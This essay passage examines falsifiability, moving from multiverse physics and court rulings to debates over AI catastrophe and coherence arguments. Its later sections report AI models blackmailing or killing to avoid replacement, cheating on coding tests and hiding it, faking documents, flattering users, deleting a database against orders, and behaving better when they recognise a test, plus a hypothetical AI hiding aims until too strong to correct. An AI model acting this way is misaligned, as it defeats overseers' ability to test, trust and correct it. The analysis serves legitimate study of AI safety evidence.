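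The physicist Sean Carroll defends the multiverse in *Beyond Falsifiability* (2018), arguing that physicists should judge it as they judge anything else, by how well it explains the data and how probable it makes them. His best evidence is a prediction Steven Weinberg made in 1987. Weinberg reasoned that if the energy of empty space varies across a multiverse, observers will find themselves only where it is small enough for galaxies to form, so he expected it to be small but probably not zero. In 1998 astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, which suggests such a value. Hugo Martel, Paul Shapiro and Weinberg calculated that between 5% and 12% of observers in such a multiverse would find a value as low as ours.

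That is a respectable likelihood, given that simple estimates from quantum theory are too large by a factor of about 10¹²⁰. But the calculation needs a way to count observers. If the multiverse is infinite, every possible value occurs infinitely often, and physicists haven't agreed on how to define which values are common. Until they do, a multiverse theory doesn't give the observations a definite probability, so Carroll's method needs an extra assumption.

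The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder disagrees with Carroll and insists that scientific theories have to be falsifiable. She doesn't mind if a testable theory also implies things nobody can observe, but she thinks debating those things isn't science. She complains more about physicists who keep producing new models that all make different predictions, so refuting one teaches us almost nothing. Falsifiability isn't enough to meet this complaint, since each of those models may be falsifiable.

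Since then some string theorists have tried to work out what their theory forbids. In 2018 Cumrun Vafa and three colleagues conjectured that it forbids a universe in which empty space has a constant positive energy, which is the simplest explanation for the universe's accelerating expansion. In March 2025 the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument team, which maps millions of galaxies, reported signs that whatever drives the acceleration is changing. The strength of the evidence ranged from 2.8 to 4.2 standard deviations, depending on which other data the team included, below the five that physicists usually want.

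If the change is real, it will support string theory only a little, because many other theories allow it too. If it isn't, physicists can give up the conjecture and keep string theory, since nobody has proved that the conjecture follows from the theory. Still, they are better off than if they had no idea what the theory forbids.

### Falsifiability in court

American judges have had to decide what counts as science, and two of their decisions rely on falsifiability. In *McLean v. Arkansas* (1982), Judge William Overton struck down a state law that required schools to give "balanced treatment" to creation science and evolution. He listed falsifiability among the essential features of science. The philosopher Larry Laudan objected that creationists' claims about the age of the earth are testable and false. Overton also found that the law's purpose was religious, so he could have struck it down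 without defining science.

*Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993) was about whether an anti-nausea drug had caused birth defects. The Supreme Court, citing Popper, told judges to consider whether an expert's theory can be and has been tested, along with its error rate, peer review and acceptance by other scientists. Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote that he was "at a loss" to know what falsifiability meant here and suspected that other judges would be too.

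When the case returned to a lower court, the judges said the families had to show that the drug more than doubled the risk. If a drug exactly doubles a risk, half of the affected children would have been affected anyway, so the drug is the more probable cause in any one case only if the increase is larger. The directional claim that the drug raises the risk was testable but too weak to win the case.

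### What scientists admit, prefer and believe

Scientists accept hypotheses that only weakly constrain what we expect to observe. Psychologists publish predictions that specify only the direction of an effect, economists publish tests that shoppers choosing at random would usually pass, and physicists publish papers on universes that nobody can observe. None of these fields requires a hypothesis to strictly constrain observations before it can be published.

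Scientists' stated standards differ from what they reward, so their preferences are less clear. Meehl, Roberts and Pashler, and Selten all rank a theory higher if it made a risky prediction that succeeded. But Meehl complained that psychologists rewarded "cuteness" in the design of experiments, and that clever designs need doubtful auxiliary assumptions, which researchers can blame when a prediction fails. He described a researcher who does this for years, becomes a full professor, and never refutes or supports any part of the theory. Ordinary psychology papers also report few negative results, which doesn't suggest that journals favour risky predictions.

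Publication is an even worse guide to belief, because a journal can publish many papers on a theory that few of its readers would bet on. Meehl (1978), in *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks*, wrote that theories in the softer parts of psychology are seldom either refuted or well supported, and "merely fade away as people lose interest".

Physicists have occasionally said what they would bet on a hypothesis. Weinberg reported that the astronomer Martin Rees would bet his dog's life on the multiverse, and that Andrei Linde, one of the inventors of inflation, would bet his own life. Weinberg said he had just enough confidence to bet the lives of Linde and Rees's dog.

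## What expected utility theory rules out about advanced AI

Like the physicists who would bet on the multiverse, Yudkowsky and others have been very confident about something nobody could observe, in their case advanced AI that didn't yet exist. Part of their case rests on expected utility theory, a mathematical account of consistent choice, so it matters how much that theory rules out.

An agent that maximises *expected utility* gives every possible outcome a number, called its utility. For each action, it multiplies each outcome's utility by its probability and adds up the results, then picks the action with the highest total. Suppose a self-driving taxi gives a utility of 10 to arriving early, 8 to arriving on time and 0 to arriving late. A shortcut that gets it there early 70% of the time and late 30% of the time has an expected utility of 7. If the main road is sure to get it there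 on time, the taxi will take that instead, because its expected utility is 8.

Agents whose preferences don't fit this pattern can lose money for nothing. Suppose a program that rents computers prefers computer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay a dollar for each swap to one it prefers. If it starts with A, it will pay to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A, ending up with the computer it started with and three dollars less.

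Arguments of this kind are known as *coherence arguments*. The case for worrying about AI builds on them like this:

1. An agent whose choices don't fit any utility function will sometimes follow a plan that is worse, by its own standards, than another plan it could have followed.
2. A sufficiently capable AI won't do that.
3. So it will choose as if it maximised expected utility.
4. An AI like that will probably pursue goals, and almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, more computing power and no one able to switch the AI off.

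The first step needs a qualification, because the theorems behind it assume that the agent can rank any two options. Suppose an agent can't rank A against B, but prefers A to A with a dollar missing. It might swap A for B, and then B for the worse version of A, leaving it a dollar worse off. But it can avoid this loss without ranking A against B, by refusing any option worse than one it has already given up.

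Most of the dispute is about the fourth step. A theory that rules out only circular preferences isn't much of a warning. It would also have to rule out something we might hope for, such as a very capable AI that turns out to be harmless even though nobody has worked out how to make it harmless.

### Ngo asks for a successful prediction

In September 2021 Yudkowsky discussed this with Richard Ngo, another AI researcher. They soon found that Yudkowsky had the stricter view. "There is something forbidden in my model that is not forbidden in yours," he said. He thought powerful AI would have to steer towards outcomes in a dangerous way. Ngo had no rival theory, but he thought Yudkowsky could be wrong about this in many ways.

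Ngo asked which successful predictions expected utility theory had made, and suggested looking in economics. Yudkowsky instead offered the Apollo space programme, since evolution shaped brains for life on the savanna and the same brains got people to the moon. When Ngo asked again for predictions, Yudkowsky said there weren't many, because people had already predicted the same things for shallower reasons. He compared this with evolutionary psychology, which implies that people will enjoy sex. That prediction impresses nobody because everybody already knew it, even though organisms might have enjoyed rolling down hills instead.

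That is a fair defence of evolutionary psychology. Our common-sense knowledge of what people enjoy came from observing them, while the theory of evolution implies it without those observations, so by Worrall's standard the fact supports the theory.

Yudkowsky's examples for expected utility theory are weaker. One was that people want some things more than others, and another was that if a regulation stops someone from making money, they will look for a way around it. Almost any theory in which people have desires implies both, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

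He did make one advance prediction about AI. He expected that a large network trained until it could solve many new problems would, by default, value some outcomes more than others and consider some more likely than others. It would then roughly multiply value by likelihood when dividing limited resources between conflicting plans. This was the kind of prediction Ngo wanted, but it had not yet come true in 2021.

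Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed most about how much this mattered. Ngo said that people easily overestimate how well an elegant theory fits the data they already have, and that advance predictions are almost the only reliable protection against this. Yudkowsky replied that we have only two major examples of general optimisation, natural selection and human beings, and have already seen what both did. He said that people who refuse to reason from these examples will end up relying on some unstated theory. He also argued that people can't make just any theory fit the past equally well if they derive its predictions validly. Ngo answered that they were disagreeing about whether Yudkowsky had derived his predictions validly.

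Yudkowsky is right about the mathematics, but he had himself defended advance prediction as a custom that guards against cheating, and Ngo was asking him to follow it.

Yudkowsky didn't claim to be as sure as a physicist. If this were thermodynamics, he said, he would tell people that they couldn't build a perpetual motion machine, and there would be no debate. As it was, he thought people should stay alert for a "miracle". He put the chance that one would save humanity at less than 10%, though largely because he thought people were unprepared to take advantage of one.

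Yudkowsky had reason to be cautious, given his own record. In 2008 he had argued that an AI that could improve itself might become enormously more capable. AI then progressed rapidly without improving itself, because developers trained it with far more computing power. Yudkowsky described his old argument as a correct one about the wrong subject. Ngo replied that it had relied on an unstated premise, that nothing else would make self-improvement much less relevant, and that with this premise the argument was incorrect. Yudkowsky accepted this. The argument from expected utility to catastrophe needs a similar auxiliary assumption, which we can't test by checking the theorems.

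### Bacteria and perpetual motion machines

In the online discussion that followed, the AI researcher John Wentworth tried to supply some predictions. Bacteria can often turn a substance A into a substance B and back again. If the round trip uses up energy, running both reactions at once is wasteful, so he predicted that the bacterium would suppress one of them. More generally, he predicted that we could assign every substance in the cell a value such that the cell suppresses any reaction whose ingredients are worth more than its products.

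To see what this forbids, suppose a cell can turn A into B, B into C, and C into A, and that each reaction uses one unit of fuel with value *t*. If the cell runs all three, the values must satisfy

A + *t* ≤ B, B + *t* ≤ C, C + *t* ≤ A

Adding these together gives 3*t* ≤ 0, which is impossible if fuel is worth anything. So the cell shouldn't run all three reactions, for the same reason that the program shouldn't swap computers in a circle.

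One loop of three reactions is a weak test, because the theory permits seven of the eight ways of switching them on or off. The test gets stricter with more loops. In a cell with 20 separate pairs of opposite reactions, the theory permits three of the four settings for each pair, so it permits only about 0.3% of all the combinations.

Wentworth added a prediction that involves uncertainty. If an organism stores fat, the value of the fat should be a weighted average of its values in the environments the organism might soon face, and the weights should be consistent.

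Wentworth said he hadn't seen any data on whether these predictions hold. But the simplest one wasn't new. Biochemists already knew that cells usually suppress the wasteful loop, which they called a *futile cycle*, and that some animals run such cycles to keep warm.

Wentworth's answer to such exceptions was that an apparent waste of energy probably does something useful that biologists haven't noticed. Another researcher, Adam Shimi, objected that this sounded as if no failed prediction could count against the theory. Wentworth replied that if biologists investigated the waste and found no hidden benefit, that would count heavily against the theory. His explanation therefore resembles the hypothesis of Neptune, because people can test it by looking in a particular place, and they may find nothing.

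Even if all of Wentworth's predictions came true, we would learn little about AI from them. Bacteria that waste fuel tend to leave fewer descendants, so anyone who accepts natural selection would expect much the same results. Using fuel efficiently also doesn't make a bacterium dangerous.

Shimi later studied Yudkowsky's writings and concluded that what Yudkowsky calls deep knowledge mainly shows what can't work. Thermodynamics rules out every perpetual motion machine, including designs nobody has thought of yet, but it doesn't determine which engine an engineer should build. Similarly, Yudkowsky often explains why a plan for making an AI safe will fail, but he seldom predicts exactly what the AI will do.

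This reading agrees with Popper, who thought that laws of nature work by forbidding things. But a prohibition is also a prediction. If perpetual motion is impossible, then any supposed perpetual motion machine will eventually stop. Every one built so far has stopped, which is why physicists no longer need to examine each new design. Expected utility theory has no comparable record of correct predictions about AI.

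Ngo doubted that expected utility theory was definite enough to be wrong about AI. He said it is well defined in a few artificial settings, but people extend it to the rest of the world by intuition. He compared asking how it might fail for AI to asking how fluid dynamics might fail for the economy, given that money flows. He admitted that the analogy was exaggerated, and he still thought there was something important in the idea of an agent that chooses actions for their consequences. He wanted advance predictions because they would help him tell a precise concept from a suggestive metaphor.

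### Every behaviour maximises something

Rohin Shah, who also works on AI safety, had raised a more basic problem in 2018, and Ngo had made a similar objection. A robot that does nothing but twitch is a perfect maximiser of expected utility if its utility function assigns 1 to each twitch at the moment it happens and 0 to anything else the robot could have done at that moment. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* makes the same point about whole histories, since whatever an agent does, it could have a utility function that ranks that history above every other.

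The hypothesis that an AI maximises some utility function is therefore compatible with anything the AI might do. A particular utility function can be extremely strict, but choosing one after watching the AI is like deciding after ten flips that a coin was rigged to produce exactly that sequence.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, accepts that his argument is technically sound but says it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. One way to reconnect coherence to observable behaviour is to specify in advance what the agent is choosing between. Suppose an AI agent has 10 credits a day to spend on hours of processing and units of storage. On Monday an hour costs 1 credit and a unit costs 2, and the agent buys 2 hours and 4 units. On Tuesday the prices are reversed, and it buys 4 hours and 2 units.

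| | Cost of 2 hours and 4 units | Cost of 4 hours and 2 units |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 10 (bought) | 8 |
| Tuesday | 8 | 10 (bought) |

The agent is as inconsistent as the shopper with the apples and bread, since on each day it could have bought the other day's basket and had 2 credits left. No fixed utility function that always rises with more processing and storage allows both choices.

The example rules out some choices only if we assume that the agent cares about these two goods, wants more of each, and keeps the same preferences from one day to the next. Someone could still explain the agent's choices by saying that it likes processing more on Tuesdays, but we can test this by offering it Monday's prices on a Tuesday.

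We can't learn from expected utility theory whether such assumptions hold for a given AI. We have to look at how people build it. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues against Shah's conclusion. By "goal-directed" she means consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely.

Training could be one such force. If developers reward an AI for what it gets done, running in circles gets it less reward, so training will tend to remove that behaviour. This is a good reason to expect capable AI systems to care about results. But it depends on how they are trained, and a different method might reward something else, such as following a procedure.

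### Tests on language models

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models have consistent preferences. They took 500 descriptions of possible outcomes, showed a model two at a time, and asked which it preferred. They reversed the order of the options to check that the model wasn't just picking the first one. They then looked for utilities that would account for the answers.

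If a model answered at random, its preferences among three outcomes would be circular a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible patterns of answers are circular. In the largest models the figure was below 1%. As models got larger, the utility of a gamble also came closer to the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its outcomes, which the theory requires it to equal.

This resembles what Yudkowsky predicted in 2021 and counts in his favour, but it hardly supports his view over the hypothesis that models learn which answers people find sensible. People seldom prefer losing a hundred dollars to losing ten, so a model that imitated them well would seldom have circular preferences either, and larger models imitate people better.

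Some of the answers were harder to explain as imitation. The preferences of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. But the models had to choose one of the two options. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) showed in *Randomness, Not Representation* how much such results depend on the format of the question. When they let GPT-4o answer that it had no preference, it mostly treated the lives as equal. Forcing a choice can make a slight bias towards certain words look like a firm ranking.

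An earlier experiment, reported in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen et al., 2023), used budgets like those in the example. GPT-3.5 divided money between two options at 25 different sets of prices for each of four kinds of decision, including gambles and food. Someone who chose at random would almost certainly contradict themselves at least once in 25 budgets. The model's choices were more consistent than those of 347 human volunteers, but became less consistent when the researchers presented the prices in an unusual way.

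GPT-3.5 was a weak model by later standards and much less capable than people at most kinds of work. If it could beat people on this test, passing the test is not a sign of great capability.

Newer work suggests that greater capability doesn't reliably make models more consistent either. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele and colleagues (2026) gave models the same task many times and looked at how they failed. A model that makes the same mistake every time might be pursuing the wrong goal, while one whose mistakes vary at random isn't steadily pursuing anything. The longer the models spent reasoning and acting, the more of their error was random. Larger models were more consistent in some experiments and less consistent in others.

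This doesn't contradict *Utility Engineering*, because a model can give consistent answers about which outcomes it prefers and still act erratically on a long task. Its behavior on the long task is more relevant to judging danger. The results may also differ for more capable models.

### Consistent and harmless

Consistency limits how an AI's preferences fit together, but not what they are about. An AI that spends all its credits on storage, whatever the prices, would pass any budget test for consistency. So would an AI that ranks people being able to switch it off above everything else.

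Suppose every dangerous AI would be consistent, and so would 90% of equally capable but harmless ones. Learning that an AI is consistent would then multiply the odds that it is dangerous by only 1 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.1. This example assumes that an inconsistent AI couldn't be dangerous, though in practice one could do a lot of damage by accident.

To judge the danger, we need to know whether an AI cares mainly about results or about how it gets them. Yudkowsky's example of the regulation suggests that we could test this by giving an AI a task, forbidding the easiest way of doing it, and leaving a loophole. If the AI cares mainly about the result, it should usually use the loophole, and if it cares mainly about respecting the rule's purpose, it should usually stop or ask for permission. Each hypothesis makes the behaviour predicted by the other unlikely. But both kinds of AI would be maximising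 some utility function, so we can't tell which kind we have from expected utility theory alone.

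## Whether predictions of AI catastrophe are unfalsifiable

Some of Yudkowsky's critics have gone further than Ngo. They say that nothing short of the catastrophe itself could count against his view. Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, made this charge in 2024, in an online discussion of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. Several people there seemed to think AI had a more than 80% chance of wiping out humanity this century unless the world paused its development. Barnett put the chance below 20%. His argument went roughly like this:

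1. MIRI's researchers claim to understand AI well enough to be confident about how its development will end.
2. People who understand something that well should be able to predict something new about what happens before the end.
3. In twenty years, MIRI's researchers have rarely done so.
4. Past technologies give us little reason to expect a disaster.
5. So we should be sceptical of a purely theoretical argument for one.

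This is an argument about credence. If it works, it shows that MIRI's researchers are too confident, not that they are wrong.

Barnett and his co-founders at Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work with AI, made this complaint in a November 2025 essay, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025). The essay responds to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares. Barnett and his co-founders agree that it would be unreasonable to demand an example of a hostile superintelligence, but they ask that a prediction about future AI follow from a theory that has evidence behind it. They call a theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes no testable predictions about earlier systems. They say this describes the book's theory, because Yudkowsky and Soares always find that new evidence was compatible with it.

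But the essay also says that Y&S's theory "would most naturally predict" that people would catch AI systems plotting to kill everyone, and that this rarely happens. If so, the theory does make a prediction about present systems, and the prediction has failed. The two complaints are consistent only if they are about different versions of the theory, as with the dragon in the garage. One version was testable and did badly, and the other has not been refuted because it no longer implies anything about present systems.

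### What the book forbids

The central claim of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quoted in *IABIED Book Review*, is that if anyone builds a superintelligence (an AI far better than people at almost any kind of thinking) "using anything remotely like current techniques", everyone on earth will die. The claim would be false if somebody built one that way and people were still alive long afterwards. Survivors could check this, so the claim is falsifiable in Popper's sense, although nobody would be left to confirm it if it came true.

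If people survived, defenders of the claim could still say that the catastrophe was yet to come, because the claim has no deadline. They could also say that the builders' methods had changed too much to count as "remotely like" today's. But the main difficulty Barnett raises is that the decisive observation would come too late to help anyone decide whether to build the AI.

Yudkowsky and Soares base their argument for the claim on how companies make AI. A training program adjusts billions of numbers, a little at a time, to improve the system's output, and no engineer decides what each number is for. They compare this to evolution, which selected our ancestors for leaving descendants but produced people who like ice cream and use birth control. They think the motives an AI gets from training will be just as hard to predict, and that a superintelligence would kill us as a side effect of pursuing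 them. A third of the book tells a story about one such AI, but they say in *Resources for Part II*, part of the book's online supplement, that the story "isn't a prediction", so finding it far-fetched doesn't refute their argument.

They do make a claim about existing AI. In *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, another page of the supplement, they write that an AI that deeply wants to help and an AI with odder motives would both be helpful in ordinary use. To tell them apart we have to look at unusual cases, and they list six:

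- An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 lied about its goals, faked legal documents and tried to write malware that spreads by itself.
- In a scenario that Anthropic constructed, nine out of ten models killed a person to avoid an update, or at least acted out a willingness to.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on coding tasks, and one user reported that it apologised and then cheated again where it was harder to spot.
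- xAI's Grok called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update.
- Chatbots drove some users to delusion, psychosis and suicide.

Yudkowsky and Soares say these cases look just like what an "alien drives" theory predicts, and nothing like what we would see if it were easy to make AI nice.

### Alien drives or human drives

Barnett and colleagues reply that all six kinds of behaviour are distinctly human, and point out that Hitler was a real person. They conclude that a "human drives" theory fits the list better, and add that such behaviour is rare in both chatbots and people.

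The "human drives" theory rules out behaviour that no person would show. The six cases include little of it, but the supplement has a second list of examples, which the essay mostly passes over. Two AI models left to talk to each other drift into strange gibberish. GPT-5 writes awful prose that other models consider delightful. A Claude model playing the video game Minecraft kept walling players into a small box to protect them. In a passage-by-passage reply, *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, S.K. adds that GPT-4o developed a persona obsessed with spirals and got users to post messages about it online.

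The "alien drives" theory rules out much less. An alien drive could resemble a human one in any particular case, and the theory allows AI to be helpful most of the time. It does rule out an AI that keeps behaving well however strange or stressful its situation.

The table gives invented probabilities for two kinds of observation under each theory.

| Observation | AI is easy to make nice | Human drives | Alien drives |
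|---|---|---|---|
| Occasional cheating, flattery or blackmail | 5% | 80% | 80% |
| Occasional behaviour that no person would show | 5% | 10% | 60% |

With these numbers, the first observation favours either kind of drive over easy niceness by 16 to 1, but it doesn't distinguish alien drives from human ones. The second favours alien drives over human ones by 6 to 1. Yudkowsky and Soares would therefore have done better to lead with the gibberish than with MechaHitler. Even the gibberish is weaker evidence than it looks, because a malfunction can produce strange output without a strange motive.

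The behavior in the six cases looks human, but that doesn't help the critics much either. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* points out that companies first train their models on vast amounts of human writing, which plausibly gives them human-like concepts of honesty and harm. That is a good reason to doubt that AI is thoroughly alien, but a system that learned from human writing would probably cheat and flatter in human ways whatever its motives were.

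The six cases were also picked from an enormous number of conversations and experiments, so they show that such failures happen, but not how often. They can support the theory only if their absence would have counted against it, a principle known as conservation of expected evidence. Would Yudkowsky and Soares have been less worried about superintelligence if none of the six had happened?

In another answer, *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, Yudkowsky and Soares seem to have changed their minds a little, but about a different question. They discuss an experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues in which models trained to write faulty code also declared themselves Nazis. The result was somewhat encouraging, since it suggested that training a model to behave well in one respect might improve it in others. Yudkowsky and Soares call it a minor "positive update"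 and now think relatively weak AI may be more useful than they had expected.

They don't extend this to superintelligence. They doubt that what the model has learned to call good is really good, and they note that an AI can have a concept of goodness without being motivated by it. So experiments affect their view of weak AI, but the forecast of extinction is protected by an auxiliary assumption that the good behaviour of weak AI is little evidence about a superintelligence.

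A reader who replied to Barnett and colleagues called the question of alien preferences "a red herring", because a human with that much power would be dangerous too. S.K. similarly says that if AI has human drives, making it safe might be no easier than stopping the Germans from supporting the Nazis. That may be right, but another reader objected that this is no longer Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. A defender who switches to it moves between versions of a theory, as the phlogiston chemists did.

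Participants in the same discussion also disputed who deserves credit for predicting such failures. One pointed out that researchers had seen similar ones before MIRI existed. In 1998, the designers of a program learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a target rewarded it for riding towards the target but didn't punish it for riding away, so it rode in circles. Cheating on coding tasks is a failure of the same kind, so anyone who knew about the bicycle could have expected it without a theory of alien drives.

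### Unfalsifiable compared with what?

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who is worried about AI, thinks the critics misuse the word "unfalsifiable". He argues that falsifiability is a relation between two theories, so calling a theory unfalsifiable can only mean that it makes the same predictions as some rival, in which case the rival is unfalsifiable too.

He supported this with a short history of the debate. MIRI said that human-level AI was coming and would kill everyone, and nearly everybody else denied both claims. As AI improved, many of them accepted that human-level AI was coming but still denied that it would kill anyone. Now that they agreed with MIRI about everything that would happen before the catastrophe, they complained that its view was unfalsifiable.

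Martin Randall, another participant, disagreed. "Jesus will come again" has no deadline, so no day without his arrival can refute it, but his arrival tomorrow would refute "Jesus will not come again".

Kokotajlo replied that someone who believes an AI catastrophe is coming must give some probability to it happening tomorrow, so every day without one is slight evidence against the belief. If the believer puts that probability at 1 in 10,000 each day, then after 10,000 uneventful days, or about 27 years, the odds on the belief should have fallen to 37% of what they were. At 1 in a billion each day, the odds would barely fall in a lifetime.

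Randall is right about Popper's definition, but Kokotajlo's point about evidence is also right and is more useful here, because nobody in this debate expects a logical refutation. If MIRI and its critics expect exactly the same observations until a catastrophe happens, then nothing observed before then can favour the critics either. Barnett needs another reason to think a catastrophe unlikely, and he has one in the record of earlier technologies. That record is an argument for a low prior probability, and calling the prediction unfalsifiable does not strengthen it.

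Kokotajlo's history proves less than he suggests, though. "AI is coming and it will kill everyone" combines two claims, like the theory about planets and ravens. The rapid progress of AI supports the first claim, but it is a reason to believe the second only for people who were unworried solely because they thought AI would never get that far.

In another online discussion in 2024, participants considered when it is a mistake to infer that a claim is false because it is unfalsifiable. One said it must be a mistake at least half the time, because the denial of an unfalsifiable claim is also unfalsifiable. Under Popper's definition, the denial can be falsifiable, as Randall's example shows. But the participant's reason holds if "unfalsifiable" means that no observation can change the claim's probability, because then none can change the probability of its denial either.

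Another participant in that discussion distinguished claims that no observation could bear on from claims that are merely hard to check in practice. On this view, we should be suspicious of claims that are hard to check but made with great confidence. This is the best version of Barnett's complaint, and it applies much more to a forecast of near-certain extinction than to the statement that AI might be very dangerous.

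### Predicting the end without the path

Yudkowsky answers Barnett's second premise by arguing that an end point can be easier to predict than the steps that lead to it. *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, Quirk's review of the book, quotes its example of an ice cube in a glass of hot water. Nobody can calculate where each molecule will go, but the ice will melt. The book calls such predictions "easy calls" and counts human extinction by superhuman AI among them. Barnett called this answer a cop-out, since forecasters usually do worse the further ahead they look.

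He is wrong if he means that we can never predict an outcome without predicting the details of how it comes about. When an atom has a half-life of one minute, nobody can predict the second at which it will decay, but the chance that it lasts an hour is about 1 in 10¹⁸. A chess player facing a strong computer program can't predict its moves but can predict that it will win.

But the theories behind these forecasts also predict what happens along the way. If the one-minute half-life is right, about half of a large sample will have decayed after a minute. Halfway through melting, the ice cube should be smaller and the water cooler. One participant in the 2024 discussion made the same point about an asteroid. An astronomer who knows that it will hit the earth may not know its colour, but can say where in the sky to look for it next week.

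We are confident that the chess program will win because it has already won thousands of games. Barnett asked what the equivalent evidence is for AI. He asked why we should picture a game with two sides at all, whether the AI would want to win, and whether winning would mean killing people or only ending up with more resources. Quirk agrees with the book that a superintelligence could defeat humanity but is less persuaded that it would choose to. He would still stop building one, whether the chance is 10% or 90%.

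The book gives a reason to expect a quiet path. At some point, an AI goes from being too weak to resist its makers to being too strong for them to correct. An AI that understood this would have strong reason to behave well until then, whatever it wanted. As Kokotajlo said, the theory would then make the same predictions as its rivals about most of the path.

### Hidden motives

Yudkowsky and Soares say that a chatbot's good behaviour shows very little about what is going on inside it, because companies train chatbots over and over until they sound friendly. In *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, they warn that an AI that acts nice 95 percent of the time isn't necessarily 95 percent nice.

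Barnett and colleagues object that we could suspect anybody of hiding bad intentions behind good behavior. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be generous or might be plotting to poison everyone, and without specific evidence of a plot, we eat the cookies. But we trust the coworker because we know a great deal about coworkers, and hardly any of them are poisoners. The cookies don't add to that trust, since generosity and a plot both make their arrival likely. We have no such record for superintelligent machines. The example does work against the argument that most possible goals would lead to disaster, since most possible reasons for bringing cookies may be sinister too, and we can't learn how often people act on those reasons by counting them.

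Good behaviour can sometimes add up to strong evidence. Suppose that an AI with good aims passes a safety test 99% of the time, and one with hidden bad aims passes 95% of the time. A single pass multiplies the odds on good aims by 0.99 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.04, which raises a probability of 50% to 51%. But 100 independent passes multiply the odds by (0.99 ÷ 0.95)^100, or about 62. Failures count for more than passes, so one failure in the hundred tests would cut the factor from 62 to about 12, and five would favour bad aims by about 62 to 1.

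This fails if the AI can tell when it is being tested. An AI with bad aims might recognise some of the tests and behave in them exactly as an AI with good aims would.

| Share of tests it recognises | Factor for good aims after 100 passes | After 1,000 passes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | about 8 × 10¹⁷ |
| 50% | 7.7 | about 730 million |
| 90% | 1.5 | 57 |
| All | 1 | 1 |

If an AI with bad aims fails to recognise even a few tests, running enough of them will still expose it. A worse problem is that we don't know which row we are in. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an AI with bad aims would recognise every test, and a 90% chance that it would recognise none. The tests are then no longer independent, because the same ability would let the AI pass all of them. As a result, 100 passes favour good aims by only about 9 to 1, and further passes can never raise that factor above 10.

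Models can already recognise many tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues showed models transcripts from tests and from real use. Given one of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Recognition also seems to change behaviour. In an experiment that Anthropic published in 2025, Claude Opus 4 had the chance to blackmail an executive who was about to replace it. It did so in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation seemed real, but in 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was probably being tested.

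Those two groups of runs may have differed in other ways, since Anthropic didn't choose what the model would conclude. Later in 2025, the company ran something closer to a controlled experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5. When it weakened the internal activity associated with suspecting a test, the model misbehaved somewhat more often.

Passing a test is still not evidence that an AI has bad aims. Suppose someone argues that an AI with bad aims would pass every test it recognised, while an honest one would fail 1% of the time. A hundred passes would then favour bad aims by 2.7 to 1. But by the same reasoning, a failure such as blackmail would prove that the AI was honest, and nobody interprets blackmail that way.

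The evidence for hidden bad aims is weak too. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2025) compared research on AI "scheming" (the secret pursuit of goals developers didn't intend) with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language. The ape researchers reported striking anecdotes, but a closer look at film of a chimpanzee called Nim showed that many of his signs followed his teachers' prompts. Summerfield and colleagues find that the work on scheming similarly relies heavily on anecdotes, attributes human traits to models too readily, and lacks a clear theory of what scheming is.

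Their criticism applies to the first two of the six cases, which came from scenarios that researchers wrote to test whether a model would misbehave. A model trained on many stories about rogue AI might continue such a scenario as if it were another of those stories. Yudkowsky and Soares partly concede this when they say that the models "showed (or at least acted out)" a willingness to kill.

Misbehaviour in ordinary use avoids that objection, but it can be weak evidence about an agent's aims. In July 2025 a coding agent made by the company Replit deleted a customer's live database, although he had told it to change nothing. The deletion served no apparent goal. An accident like this is good evidence that an agent is unreliable, but an unreliable agent could have good or bad aims.

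In his 2024 dialogue *"Empiricism!" as Anti-Epistemology*, Yudkowsky argues against relying on a good record. In it, a spokesman for an investment fund says that every investor so far has been paid, and dismisses the warning of its collapse as mere theory. The fund is a Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with later investors' money. Such a scheme pays on time until the day it fails, so each payment is about as likely as it would be from an honest fund.

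The comparison with a Ponzi scheme is a good reply to anyone who thinks a long run of successes must be strong evidence, but it doesn't show that AI resembles one. We know how Ponzi schemes end because many have collapsed, and an auditor can expose one early by asking where the money comes from. To do the same for an AI, researchers would have to look for its aims inside the system or devise tests it can't distinguish from real work.

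### What the case for iteration forbids

Barnett and colleagues expect developers to make AI safe as engineers made cars and planes safe, by releasing successive versions and fixing what goes wrong. They say this has worked from GPT-1 to GPT-5, with the models becoming much easier to control as OpenAI found and corrected problems. They see no reason to expect a sudden jump from an AI too weak to resist control to one that can destroy humanity. Microsoft, they point out, would be hard to shut down but can't take over the world. They expect AI to pass through a similar stage, in which people will be able to see and correct its faults.

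The three critics' forecast is functionally unfalsifiable by the standard of their own essay. If a new model causes no trouble, or causes trouble and the developers respond, either result counts as iteration working, since finding faults is part of the process. Only a disaster that nobody can repair would clearly refute the forecast, and that same late observation would settle the matter for Yudkowsky and Soares.

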